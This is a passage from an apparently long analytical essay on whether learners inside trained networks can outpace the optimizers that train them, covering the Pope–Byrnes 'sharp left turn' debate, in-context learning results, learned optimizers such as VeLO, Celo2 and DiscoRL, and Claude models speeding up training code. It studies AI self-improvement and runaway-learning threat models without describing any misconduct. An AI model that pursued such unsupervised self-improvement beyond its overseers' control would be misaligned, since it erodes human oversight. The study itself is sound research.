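The total for each update in the third row is within a factor of three of Pope's figure for one brain. But 500 separate attempts can't build on one another as a single brain's experiences can, so the length of one attempt is the better comparison. Even an agent that works for hours takes only about a thousandth as many steps in one attempt as Pope's figure for a brain. At 100 tokens per second, it would have to run for about 139 days between updates to take 1.2 billion steps.

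Steps are also a crude unit. Many tokens are routine words from which the model learns nothing, whereas Pope assumed that every brain update was a step of learning. A gradient update can adjust billions of weights at once, so it probably accomplishes far more than a generation of selection. Both corrections make the inner process's advantage smaller than the ratio suggests.

Reinforcement learning, however, has moved closer to evolution in how little feedback it provides. A network learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but when a checker only passes or fails the final answer, 500 attempts provide at most 500 bits of feedback, even if they contain 15 million tokens of reasoning. Natural selection similarly depends on whether an animal left offspring, regardless of what it thought or learned during its life.

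Another reader answered the question put to Pope by pointing out two remaining differences between training and evolution. Training can adjust the weights using the contents of the reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The network also doesn't start again from random weights after each attempt, as an evolution-like process would require. This reader expected developers to replace readable reasoning with internal codes, which might shrink the first difference by making it harder to train on particular steps.

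These differences matter more than the ratio. Suppose a model discovers a useful trick halfway through a long attempt and solves the problem. The next update makes similar reasoning more likely, so training retains part of what the model found. An inner learner can therefore learn much faster than gradient descent during an attempt without getting further and further ahead of it, as long as training keeps incorporating what the inner learner finds.

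### Keeping what was learned

Once training has stopped, a system in use may take billions of steps while its weights stay fixed, so the ratio of inner to outer steps has no upper limit. The results of those steps can't be used in training, and their lasting effect depends on whether the system keeps anything it learns after the task ends.

One of Pope's critics suggested testing GPT-4 by explaining something new to it, then opening a new chat to see whether it still knows. A model without lasting memory will have forgotten. By Pope's account, human progress sped up sharply when learners found a way to avoid this kind of loss, so giving models a memory they can keep and improve could matter a great deal.

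How much an agent's notes can pass on depends on how much experience they draw from. If they preserve a ten-thousandth of a million-step session, they retain 100 steps' worth of learning, compared with 120,000 in Pope's calculation for one person. But many copies of a model can work at once. A million sessions a day of 10,000 tokens each would produce 900 billion tokens in 90 days, 750 times Pope's figure for one brain. Keeping a ten-thousandth of that would leave 90 million tokens of notes. Much of this material would be repetitive or wrong, and each session would need a good way to find the relevant part.

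Lasting memory lets an inner learner begin one attempt where an earlier one ended, whereas a longer attempt gives it more steps before it starts afresh. A system with both could accumulate results between weight updates, as people accumulate inventions between genetic changes.

Notes may still be a poor substitute for weights, for the reasons Byrnes gave. Another participant in the debate replied that it is usually fairly easy to train a model on what it worked out while running, which moves the result into the weights. If that's right, lasting memory needn't give the inner learner a permanent advantage over gradient descent, because developers could let a system learn through notes for a while and then train it on them.

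### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Remembering more helps only if the memories are right. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. He thinks that Pope explains how culture transmits ideas but not how people generate and select them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without being given new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, discard it if it doesn't, and get better at judging ideas.

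Software can easily check chess games and formal proofs, but Byrnes sees no comparable automatic check for military strategy, philosophy or running a business, so he thinks a general system needs its own judgment. In January 2025 he wrote that the AI models publicly available then could judge ideas but couldn't accumulate the results significantly beyond a single context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. He concluded that the sharp left turn had not happened yet.

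Pope also considers judgment essential. He argues that a system can learn by itself in a field if it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. It generates many answers, keeps the best, trains on them and repeats. Pope expects progress to stall in most real-world subjects because the system's scores for its answers eventually stop tracking their real quality. Byrnes replies that human judgment has kept improving in subjects where there is no perfect way to score answers.

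Pope and Byrnes also disagree about how much new data progress requires. Pope expects a system to need data from any new field it wants to master. Byrnes thinks progress needs experiments but also depends on judgment in choosing and learning from them, since some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements. In an earlier exchange, a participant imagined spending a week looking for a good AI experiment, either by reading random papers at one second per word or by choosing what to read, stopping to think and rereading confusing passages. The second way would obviously work much better for a person, and ordinary training on text is more like the first.

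An opponent accepted this but denied that it made a sudden leap likely, because current AI is inefficient in many ways and self-directed learning could improve as gradually as everything else. As of that discussion in 2023, predicting more text was still the more efficient way to train a model. A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay also expected gradual progress, because small gains in accuracy require very large increases in computation.

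Byrnes answered that greater computation is a separate way to improve. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do, and they made stone tools. Their descendants built nuclear weapons without bigger brains or an outside designer who improved their training. To remove evolution from the comparison, he imagined a designer named Ev who created those early humans, left them alone, and returned today. She would find their descendants doing things far beyond anything she had prepared them for. He expects she would be even more surprised if she came back in another 100,000 years.

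This story answers part of Pope's objection, because it has a runaway learner but no slow outer optimizer that discards each generation's learning. It assumes that the learners can keep and correct what they discover, and that nobody intervenes. It doesn't require the change to be sudden. Byrnes thinks the transition in AI will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

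## Networks that learn from their input, compared with gradient descent

Researchers can compare some inner learners directly with gradient descent by giving both the same small problem. On linear regression, trained networks with several layers need far fewer steps than plain gradient descent. This advantage shrinks or disappears when researchers count arithmetic operations instead of steps, or change the kind of problem.

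### The regression test

The usual test is the regression problem from Raventós and colleagues' experiment, in which a network predicts the next output from the examples in its input. For example, if the hidden numbers are *w* = (2, −1), the input *x* = (3, 4) gives the output *y* = 2. In this version, every training problem has new random hidden numbers, so memorizing old ones doesn't help.

This experiment uses gradient descent in two ways. The base optimizer, usually a variant of gradient descent called Adam, adjusts all the network's weights over a huge number of problems. The gradient descent that the network is compared with starts from zero on a single problem and adjusts only its estimate of *w*, which might contain 20 numbers. A network that does better in this comparison has outperformed the update rule on a small problem, but it hasn't outperformed the training run that produced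 it.

### From one gradient step to something faster

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, proved that a transformer with suitable weights could carry out steps of gradient descent or of an exact regression method. When they trained transformers on problems with eight hidden numbers and no noise, the predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares, which finds the *w* with the smallest total squared error. They matched a single step of gradient descent much less well. With shallower networks or noisier data, the predictions were closer to those of other standard methods.

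Similar predictions don't prove that two systems use the same procedure, so the next step was to look at the weights. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied a simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. If gradient descent starts from *w* = 0 and takes one step of size η on *N* examples, its prediction for a new input *x* is

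(η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*).

This means adding up the earlier outputs, each weighted by the product of its input and the new input. A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sum. When the researchers trained a single layer, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. The trained layer performed the same as one step of gradient descent with the best step size.

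Deeper networks outperformed gradient descent. Two layers did better than two steps, and five layers did better than five, even though the researchers had tuned the step sizes. The networks behaved like a variant the researchers named GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer so that later steps progress faster. The researchers called the trained networks "mesa-optimizers", a term from Hubinger and colleagues.

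Networks learn something like gradient descent, plausibly because attention multiplies inputs together, while solving a regression problem exactly requires a kind of division. Gradient descent achieves the same result through repeated multiplication and addition, according to *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026).

These networks had been trained on regression problems, so learning from examples was the task itself. In a second paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks only to predict the next item in sequences produced by simple simulated systems. The networks still learned to fit a model to each new sequence as they processed it, and their predictions improved as the sequence got longer. Training on next-item prediction can therefore produce a learning procedure, at least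 when the sequences are this regular.

### Newton's method in the layers

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, asked how fast the learned procedure is. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 hidden numbers and up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and trained a separate readout for each layer to get that layer's predictions. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps of a known method that best matched those predictions.

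One of these methods was gradient descent. If *X* is the table of inputs, *y* the list of outputs and *S* = *X*ᵀ*X*, its update is

*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ − η(*Sw*ₖ − *X*ᵀ*y*).

Another was an iterative form of Newton's method, which gradually improves an estimate *M* of the inverse of *S*:

*M*ₖ₊₁ = 2*M*ₖ − *M*ₖ*SM*ₖ, with *w*ₖ = *M*ₖ*X*ᵀ*y*.

With a single hidden number, *S* is an ordinary number, say 4, and *M* should approach 0.25. Starting from 0.1, the Newton updates give 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499. The shortfall, as a fraction of 0.25, goes from 60% to 36%, 13%, 1.7% and 0.03%, because each update squares it. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the shortfall by 0.6 each time, so it needs 15 steps to match four Newton updates and 1,023 steps to match ten.

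With one hidden number, a better step size would let gradient descent finish in a single step. But with many, the same step size has to suit every direction. The *condition number* κ is the ratio of the steepest curvature of the error to the shallowest. If κ is 100, a step size that suits the steepest direction removes only about 1% of the remaining error in the shallowest direction at each step. To reduce the error to ε, gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps, written O(κ log(1/ε)). The Newton method needs O(log κ + log log(1/ε)). Ignoring the constants that this notation leaves out, the difference looks like this:

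| Condition number κ | Target error ε | Gradient descent, κ ln(1/ε) | Newton, log₂ κ + log₂ log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 69 | 7 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,380 | 11 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹² | 2,760 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 138,000 | 18 |

The transformer progressed at the same rate as Newton's method, with each layer between the third and ninth making about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some individual layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

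Fu and colleagues also tested problems with a condition number of 100. The steep directions differed from problem to problem, so the network couldn't learn one fixed correction for all of them. It still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, while gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge.

The researchers proved that a transformer can carry out *k* Newton iterations with *k* + 8 layers. They don't claim that the trained network uses this exact method, since its predictions also improved across layers at a rate similar to BFGS, another method that estimates curvature. An LSTM, an older type of network with more limited memory, did not learn anything similar. Its errors were much larger, and its predictions didn't improve from layer to layer.

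### A variant of gradient descent that keeps up

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, later proved that GD++, with suitable settings, also needs only O(log κ + log log(1/ε)) steps. So the papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. GD++ is fast because it transforms the inputs in a way that reduces the condition number, which plain gradient descent cannot do. Fu and colleagues regard the proof as support for their own result.

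Vladymyrov and colleagues also tried a harder problem, in which the network had to adjust for varying amounts of noise. GD++ did badly because it treated the noise as constant. Networks trained on the harder problem did better than GD++ and several versions of ridge regression. The networks' procedure seemed to combine something like momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, with a correction for the noise level.

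More recent work suggests that training finds such procedures quite reliably. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained simplified transformers to fill in the missing block of a table under three conditions: with full access to the data, with a narrow limit on how much each layer could process, and with the data split between several machines. The same two-line update rule emerged each time. It is closely related to GD++, and the researchers proved that it has the faster kind of convergence when all the data are available.

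Some of the advantage comes from being tuned to typical training problems. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. It proves that the transformer's best weights implement gradient descent with a built-in rescaling tuned to typical training inputs. If one input is usually ten times as large as another, the error curves 100 times as steeply in its direction, and the network can correct for this before it receives any examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that the learned rule depends strongly on the training problems and may be much faster than plain gradient descent on typical ones.

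### What the advantage amounts to

Counting steps makes the network look more efficient than it is. With 20 hidden numbers, a step of gradient descent takes about 400 multiplications once *S* is known, so 2,000 steps take 800,000. A Newton iteration takes about 16,000 because it multiplies whole matrices, so 21 iterations take 336,000. Newton's method therefore needs almost 100 times fewer steps but only about 2.4 times fewer multiplications. Solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes only about 2,700. A transformer with millions of weights performs hundreds of millions of multiplications just to read the 40 examples, so the trained network is an extremely wasteful way to solve linear regression.

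On problems without noise, the network learns no more from each example than gradient descent does. Both approach the same least-squares answer, but the network gets there in fewer steps. With noisy data, the network can need fewer examples, mainly because it has learned from training how much noise and what kind of hidden numbers are typical.

The learned procedure also can't replace the process that trained it. The Newton method works on a matrix with a row and a column for every number it solves for, so for a network with a billion weights, the matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. Plain gradient descent needs only one slope per weight, which is a large part of why developers use it, or variants like Adam, despite its slow convergence.

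The inner learner can lose its advantage on problems unlike those it was trained on. After learning to predict sequences, the networks in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* could also solve regression problems, but not very well. They had learned to link each item to the next, which is correct in a continuous sequence. In a list of separate examples, this also links each output to the unrelated input that follows. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved a stricter limit for their simplified transformers, which can't accurately represent even the square of one input, however many layers they have. Gradient descent can fit such a function when given a model that can represent it.

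This narrow ability takes a lot of training. Akyürek and colleagues trained each network for 500,000 rounds on problems with 40 examples, or at least 20 million examples in total. The trained network can then solve a new problem from a few dozen examples.

It's also debatable whether these networks contain optimizers as Hubinger and colleagues define them, which would require a search guided by an explicit objective. The Newton update follows a fixed formula and never compares candidate answers by their error. The same is true of gradient descent, though, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an optimizer. If repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce an error is enough, the deeper networks qualify, though they are still far from a system that compares plans.

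### TabPFN

Learning from the input can save a lot of time on problems harder than linear regression. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from small tables of data. A table might list the test results of several hundred patients, with a known diagnosis for most of them. TabPFN reads the whole table and predicts the missing diagnoses without changing its weights. Its attention works across the columns and down the rows.

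The developers trained the model on about 130 million artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect. They compared it with standard methods on real tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The strongest competitors were methods such as CatBoost that combine many small decision trees, and the others included ordinary neural networks trained separately on each table.

On 29 classification tables, TabPFN had an average score of 0.939 with its default settings, against 0.752 for CatBoost. The scale gives 1 to the best method on each table and 0 to the worst, so it exaggerates small differences in accuracy. When each method had four hours for tuning, the averages were 0.952 and 0.822. With its default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per table and scored higher than its competitors did after four hours of tuning.

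This is a better result for an inner learner than the regression experiments, because it involves real data and saves time. Training took about two weeks on eight graphics processors, or roughly 2,700 processor-hours. That equals about 670 four-hour tuning runs, so a widely used system can soon make up for it. However, much of the credit belongs to the people who designed the artificial tables, since the tables determine the assumptions about real data built into TabPFN.

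The first version, from 2022, could handle only about 1,000 training rows. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, accepts up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Its developers report that it matches AutoGluon 1.4, which combines many methods, including the previous TabPFN, and was tuned for four hours. The range of tables on which an inner learner can compete has therefore grown quickly, although the developers chose that range.

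### Agents that learn by trial and error

An agent has to collect its own examples, so it matters how much experience it needs. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network whose memory lasted through several attempts at the same task and was erased before the next task. A slow reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights across many tasks. The researchers hoped the network's memory would come to work as a faster learning algorithm.

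In one family of tasks, the agent faced a row of slot machines with unknown odds and had to divide its pulls between testing machines and using the best one so far. The trained network did about as well as strategies that mathematicians had designed for this problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it did worse than the best of them, the Gittins index. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the index, it performed as well as the index did. So the network could have represented a better learner, but the reinforcement learning algorithm hadn't found it.

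The inner learner needed far less experience than its trainer, which used hundreds of thousands of pulls for each update to the weights. At those settings, if the trainer started afresh on a new row of machines, it wouldn't complete a single update in 500 pulls. But the trainer's problem was also harder, because it had to find a strategy for every such row, while the network only had to apply that strategy to one.

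Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They recorded a reinforcement learning algorithm as it gradually improved on many tasks, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a dark room. The transformer improved from one attempt to the next with its weights fixed, and it needed less experience than the algorithm it imitated.

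Part of this gain arose because the original algorithm learned slowly from many copies of the agent running at once, while the transformer could learn from a record of just one of them. Leaving out some of the attempts in a record makes the improvement look faster, and a transformer trained on such records learns to improve faster. The algorithm that the transformer surpassed produced the training data, but the transformer's base optimizer was gradient descent on prediction errors.

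### Whether language models do the same

Language models also learn from examples in their input, but it is much less clear how. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the regression experiments provide little evidence about language models. Those experiments mostly trained networks on the same kind of problem they were tested on, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The weights von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand would also require some weight matrices in a model the size of LLaMA-7B to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices have far fewer.

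Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples. This rules out an exact match with that form of gradient descent, but doesn't by itself rule out methods that take examples one at a time, whose results also depend on order. Shen and colleagues left the question open, but found clear differences between in-context learning and gradient descent across several datasets and measures.

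Earlier evidence that learning from the input resembles gradient descent now looks weaker too. Some researchers had found that examples in the input cause internal changes similar to those caused by training on the same examples. But *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reports that untrained transformers do as well on these measures of similarity as trained ones. The measures therefore can't show that training produced a learner resembling gradient descent.

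Later theory has moved a little closer to real language models. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied classification with the standard form of attention instead of the simplified one. They found that a trained layer takes a kind of gradient step whose size depends on the input and is smaller when many examples lie close to the new case. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the analysis to logistic regression. Both papers still study small networks on artificial problems.

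The relative capability of a language model and gradient descent depends less on whether the model imitates gradient descent than on which learns more from the same material. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either in their input or through additional training by gradient descent. Models were often better at drawing certain conclusions, such as reversing a stated relationship, when the information was in the input. There were exceptions, and additional training worked better when the training data also included inferences that the model had drawn from material in its input.

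On labelled examples, gradient descent can still outperform learning from the input. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, trained an 11-billion-weight model on a few dozen examples per task. It was more accurate than GPT-3, a model about 16 times as large that was given examples in its input. This shows that a model that learns from its input won't always outperform a smaller one given a little more gradient descent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method, because the two models also had different earlier training.

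## Trained systems that improve on the methods that trained them

Some trained systems can train another network, unlike the networks that beat gradient descent at linear regression. A learned update rule takes over adjusting a network's weights, and language models now rewrite the code that runs the training. Because both do part of the work of the process that produced them, they can be compared with it directly on that work.

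Researchers build learned update rules on purpose, so a success shows that training can find a better rule, but not how often a capable optimizer emerges when no one is trying to build one.

### A network in place of the formula

Plain gradient descent subtracts η∇*L*(*w*) from the weights at each step. A learned update rule subtracts the output of a second network instead:

*w* − *U*(∇*L*(*w*), other information; θ),

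where θ stands for the second network's own weights. If *U* simply multiplies the slopes by η, the result is plain gradient descent, so the space of possible rules includes the old rule and a vast number of others.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually large attempt to find one rule for training almost any network, a "versatile learned optimizer". For each block of weights in the network being trained, a network with a memory takes in the current loss, its recent slopes and the fraction of the training run completed. It then sets the weights of a second network, which computes the change to each individual weight. The second network has only four units in each hidden layer because it has to run once for every weight at every step.

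Training VeLO took two loops. In the inner loop, VeLO trained a small network from a random start to the end of its run. In the outer loop, the researchers adjusted VeLO's weights to lower the network's final training loss. Calculating the exact slope of that loss through thousands of training steps tends to be unstable, so they estimated it with a method called evolution strategies. This method nudges VeLO's weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction, trains a network with each version, and compares the results. The researchers combined many such comparisons into an estimate of the slope and passed it to Adam, the standard variant of gradient descent. VeLO's base optimizer was therefore evolution strategies combined with Adam.

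The outer loop ran for about four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. The inner tasks included training image classifiers, language models and other learned update rules.

Metz and colleagues then tested VeLO on 83 small tasks against Adam with the best of about 15 step sizes. On every task, Adam needed more steps to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. It needed over four times as many on about half the tasks, and over 16 times as many on 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam.

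Some of VeLO's behaviour was also new. It started with small steps, increased them, and shrank them again toward the end of training, a schedule people usually have to program. Its step sizes differed between blocks of weights by up to a factor of a million, which none of the hand-written rules in the comparison produced. Sometimes the loss levelled off or rose for a while and then fell sharply just before the end, which makes sense because VeLO was selected only on the final loss.

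If these results held for neural networks in general, VeLO would have clearly surpassed Adam, the update rule that had trained it.

### An independent test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-written rules on four larger tasks from a public benchmark: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying photographs and predicting properties of molecules. They left the hand-written rules at their default settings. For each task, they set a target level of performance and measured how long each rule took to reach it, once on the training data and once on validation data, which the network had not trained on. Scores in the table range from 0, for a rule that never comes close to the fastest, to 1, for a rule that is the fastest on all four tasks.

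| Update rule | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, set for a run 75% as long | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Two momentum methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

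VeLO did much worse than Adam on training loss, the measure its own training had rewarded, but did well on validation data. Rezk and colleagues suspect that the good validation results are partly accidental. On several of these tasks, fitting the training data too closely makes a network worse on new data, so a rule that fits it less closely can do better. Some of VeLO's steps also take longer, so it stops after fewer steps when time is fixed. Based on their timings, a VeLO step took about 39% longer than a hand-written rule's on the click task and about 18% longer on photographs, but hardly any longer on the other two.

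The final losses were just as mixed. On molecules, VeLO had the lowest training loss of the six rules but the highest validation loss. On photographs, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, but its validation loss was the lowest of the six.

Rezk and colleagues also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user has to state in advance how many steps the run will take. VeLO met the training target in time on the click task only when set for the shorter run, and on the molecule task only when set for the full run.

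The comparison covered only four tasks, and no rule did best on all of them. Metz and colleagues had used the same benchmark and found that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six tasks, but they compared it only with Adam, and by the training loss at the end of a run. The 83 small tasks resembled those VeLO had trained on, while the benchmark tasks were much larger. Most likely, VeLO is much better than Adam on problems like those it trained on, and its advantage shrinks or disappears on others. The regression networks in the previous section had the same weakness.

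Whether VeLO was worth the computation used to train it depends on how much it saves on new tasks. If it made training four times as fast, it would save three quarters of the computation, and users would recover the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it after applying it to work that would otherwise take about 5,300 TPU-months. If it saved 10%, they would have to apply it to 40,000 TPU-months of work, and if it saved nothing, they would never recover the computation.

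### VeLO in its producer's role

Metz and colleagues list many of VeLO's failures. It fell behind on networks with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-written rule that used a quarter as much data per step. Its performance also declined on runs approaching 200,000 steps, the longest in its own training. It performed poorly on a network that another rule had already partly trained. In one of two tests on teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the robot learned only to stand still.

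An appendix reports the most relevant test of relative capability. VeLO came from a process that trained an update rule, so the researchers used VeLO to train update rules too. They began with small rules that each trained a single image classifier. Using slopes estimated by evolution strategies, VeLO matched or beat Adam in two of three cases and diverged in the third, meaning the loss kept getting worse. On a mixture of small image tasks, VeLO matched a well-tuned Adam at training a simple update rule, but when it trained a rule built like VeLO itself, it diverged at first. Averaging over four times as many tasks per step made the slopes less noisy and training more stable, although VeLO still trailed Adam.

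Metz and colleagues used about 4,000 machines to have VeLO train a copy of itself. The loss fell at first, then diverged after about 500 steps. But at this scale VeLO was able to keep improving an older learned update rule from 2020. They concluded that self-improving update rules were out of reach at the time.

VeLO surpassed Adam at training many ordinary networks but was far worse at training VeLO itself, which Adam had done. VeLO was trained mostly on classifiers and small language models, where gradients are fairly reliable and a run takes little compute. Training VeLO required estimating how a tiny change to an update rule affects the outcome of thousands of training steps, which is a much noisier problem. A trained optimizer can therefore be better than the one that trained it at the tasks it was selected for without being able to replace it.

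VeLO's limits are weaker evidence about what might emerge inside a large language model. A learned update rule can use only a few operations per weight, or it takes more computation than it saves. An inner learner that works on the contents of its input doesn't have this constraint, because it handles thousands of words rather than billions of weights and can use much of the network on each word. If inner optimizers are weak, it will probably be for reasons other than this constraint.

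### Cheaper successors

Later researchers applied the same idea with far less computation. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an update rule in 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor. VeLO's training took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, although the chips aren't directly comparable. They trained Celo2 on only four image-classification tasks, all using images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

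Its developers nevertheless report that it outperformed both VeLO and AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, at training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task a million times larger than any in its own training. On a large image classifier, it reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps. That run lasted 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as any in its training. On Atari video games, it roughly matched well-tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at a much lower score.

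If these results hold up, the process that produced Celo2 was very weak compared with Celo2 itself. A few hours of trial and error on tiny pictures produced a rule that works on language models, which the vastly larger search behind VeLO failed to do. The difference lay mostly in the design. VeLO's rule also controls the size of its steps, and this part transferred poorly to large networks. Moudgil and colleagues removed it, so Celo2 sets only the direction and relative size of the changes within each block of weights. The user picks the overall step size, and a hand-written schedule changes it over the run.

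Celo2 contains a lot of human design. It borrows an orthogonalization step from Muon, a recent hand-written rule, to even out each update so that a few dominant directions don't swamp the rest. It also uses AdamW instead of the learned rule to update some of the weights. Moudgil and colleagues found that both additions improved the results. They describe the full version as competitive with Muon, but because it includes Muon's central step, it is unclear how much the learned part contributes. The comparisons are also the developers' own, and no independent group has yet tested Celo2 as Rezk's group tested VeLO.

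In July 2026, learned rules still had not displaced hand-written ones. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), one of whom had also worked on Celo2, write that learned rules are often unable to compete with Adam and Muon. They blame the usual practice of training the rules on short runs, which wastes computation on what the rules can already do. Their method, ELO, shifts computation to the longer runs where a rule starts to fail, and adds guidance from an expert. It takes less than seven hours on one processor and substantially improves the learned rules they applied it to, both on long runs and on unfamiliar tasks.

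These comparisons concern only the update rule, the narrowest of the four senses of "base optimizer". A better rule makes each step more effective, but people still chose the practice tasks, decided what information the rule would receive and, in Celo2's case, removed the part that had failed.

### A reinforcement learning rule that nobody wrote

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards which actions to take, so the update rule must also specify what the network should aim to change. A typical hand-written algorithm makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Researchers develop such algorithms through theory, intuition, and trial and error. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, published a paper in *Nature* on DiscoRL, an algorithm that an automated process had discovered.

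DiscoRL has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, an agent plays a game and learns by reducing a loss function. A second network, the meta-network, produces that function from the agent's rewards and predictions, whereas in an ordinary algorithm people write it down as an equation. The agent also makes extra predictions that have no meaning fixed in advance, so that the meta-network can use them in any way that helps the agent learn.

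The outer loop improves the meta-network. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn from the same meta-network. The system estimates how well they perform and calculates a *meta-gradient*, which indicates how to change the meta-network so that agents trained with it would perform better. At first the meta-network is random and agents learn nothing useful from it, but over many rounds it becomes a fast and effective learning algorithm. The outer loop uses an ordinary hand-written gradient method, except that it computes the gradients through the agents' whole learning process.

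The researchers discovered one version, Disco57, on the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. They then used it unchanged to train agents on two collections of unfamiliar games and 3D environments. For a second version, Disco103, they added those collections to the discovery process and tested the result on three further games, including NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules beat many existing algorithms and beat or came close to the best ones on several benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with far more weights and data than those in the discovery process, and performed better as the researchers added more varied environments.

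The extra predictions tracked real features of the games. Some were of large rewards, and others were of how uncertain the agent would soon be about what to do. Nobody had specified either kind, although people had designed the system so that such predictions could appear.

DiscoRL is better evidence than VeLO that a learned rule can outperform hand-written ones outside the tasks it was selected on. Experts had spent years developing the strongest rules it was compared with, so in this one respect the automated process did better than the human designers, who count as part of the "base optimizer" in the broad sense of the term.

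It is less clear that the discovered rule surpassed the process that found it. The benchmarks measure how well a rule trains agents to play games, whereas the outer loop evaluated and adjusted a learning rule, using hundreds of agents at once. The discovered rule would have to do the same task to compete with the outer loop directly. VeLO's failure to train its own copy is a reason not to assume that the discovered rule could.

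An agent using the discovered rule also still updates its weights by gradient descent on a loss. The meta-network supplies a better loss, which is the part of the method that requires some judgement about what is worth learning.

### Language models that speed up training code

VeLO and DiscoRL were each trained for one purpose. Language models are closer to an optimizer that emerges without developers intending it. Developers train them to write code, but their ability to improve a training program presumably comes from much broader training, and they apply it to whatever goal the user describes.

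Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company runs on every new Claude model. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

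This loop is a search, because the model proposes versions of a program and keeps those that score well on an explicit measure. It would arguably meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, except that its objective comes from the instructions rather than from training. On this task, the model also works much faster than an individual engineer and gets much better results.

Anthropic warns against taking the factor of 52 to mean that it can now train its models 52 times as fast, because the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was. Code that experts have tuned for months leaves much less to gain. The comparisons between models, and between a model and a person on the same program, are more informative, although the human figure covers at most one working day and doesn't show how far a person would get in a month.

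Faster code also doesn't make the update rule better. A program that ran plain gradient descent before may run exactly the same gradient descent afterwards, only faster. The model has improved on what engineers do, which is part of the "base optimizer" in the broader senses of the term, but not necessarily on the base optimizer in the narrowest sense.

### Running research and choosing it

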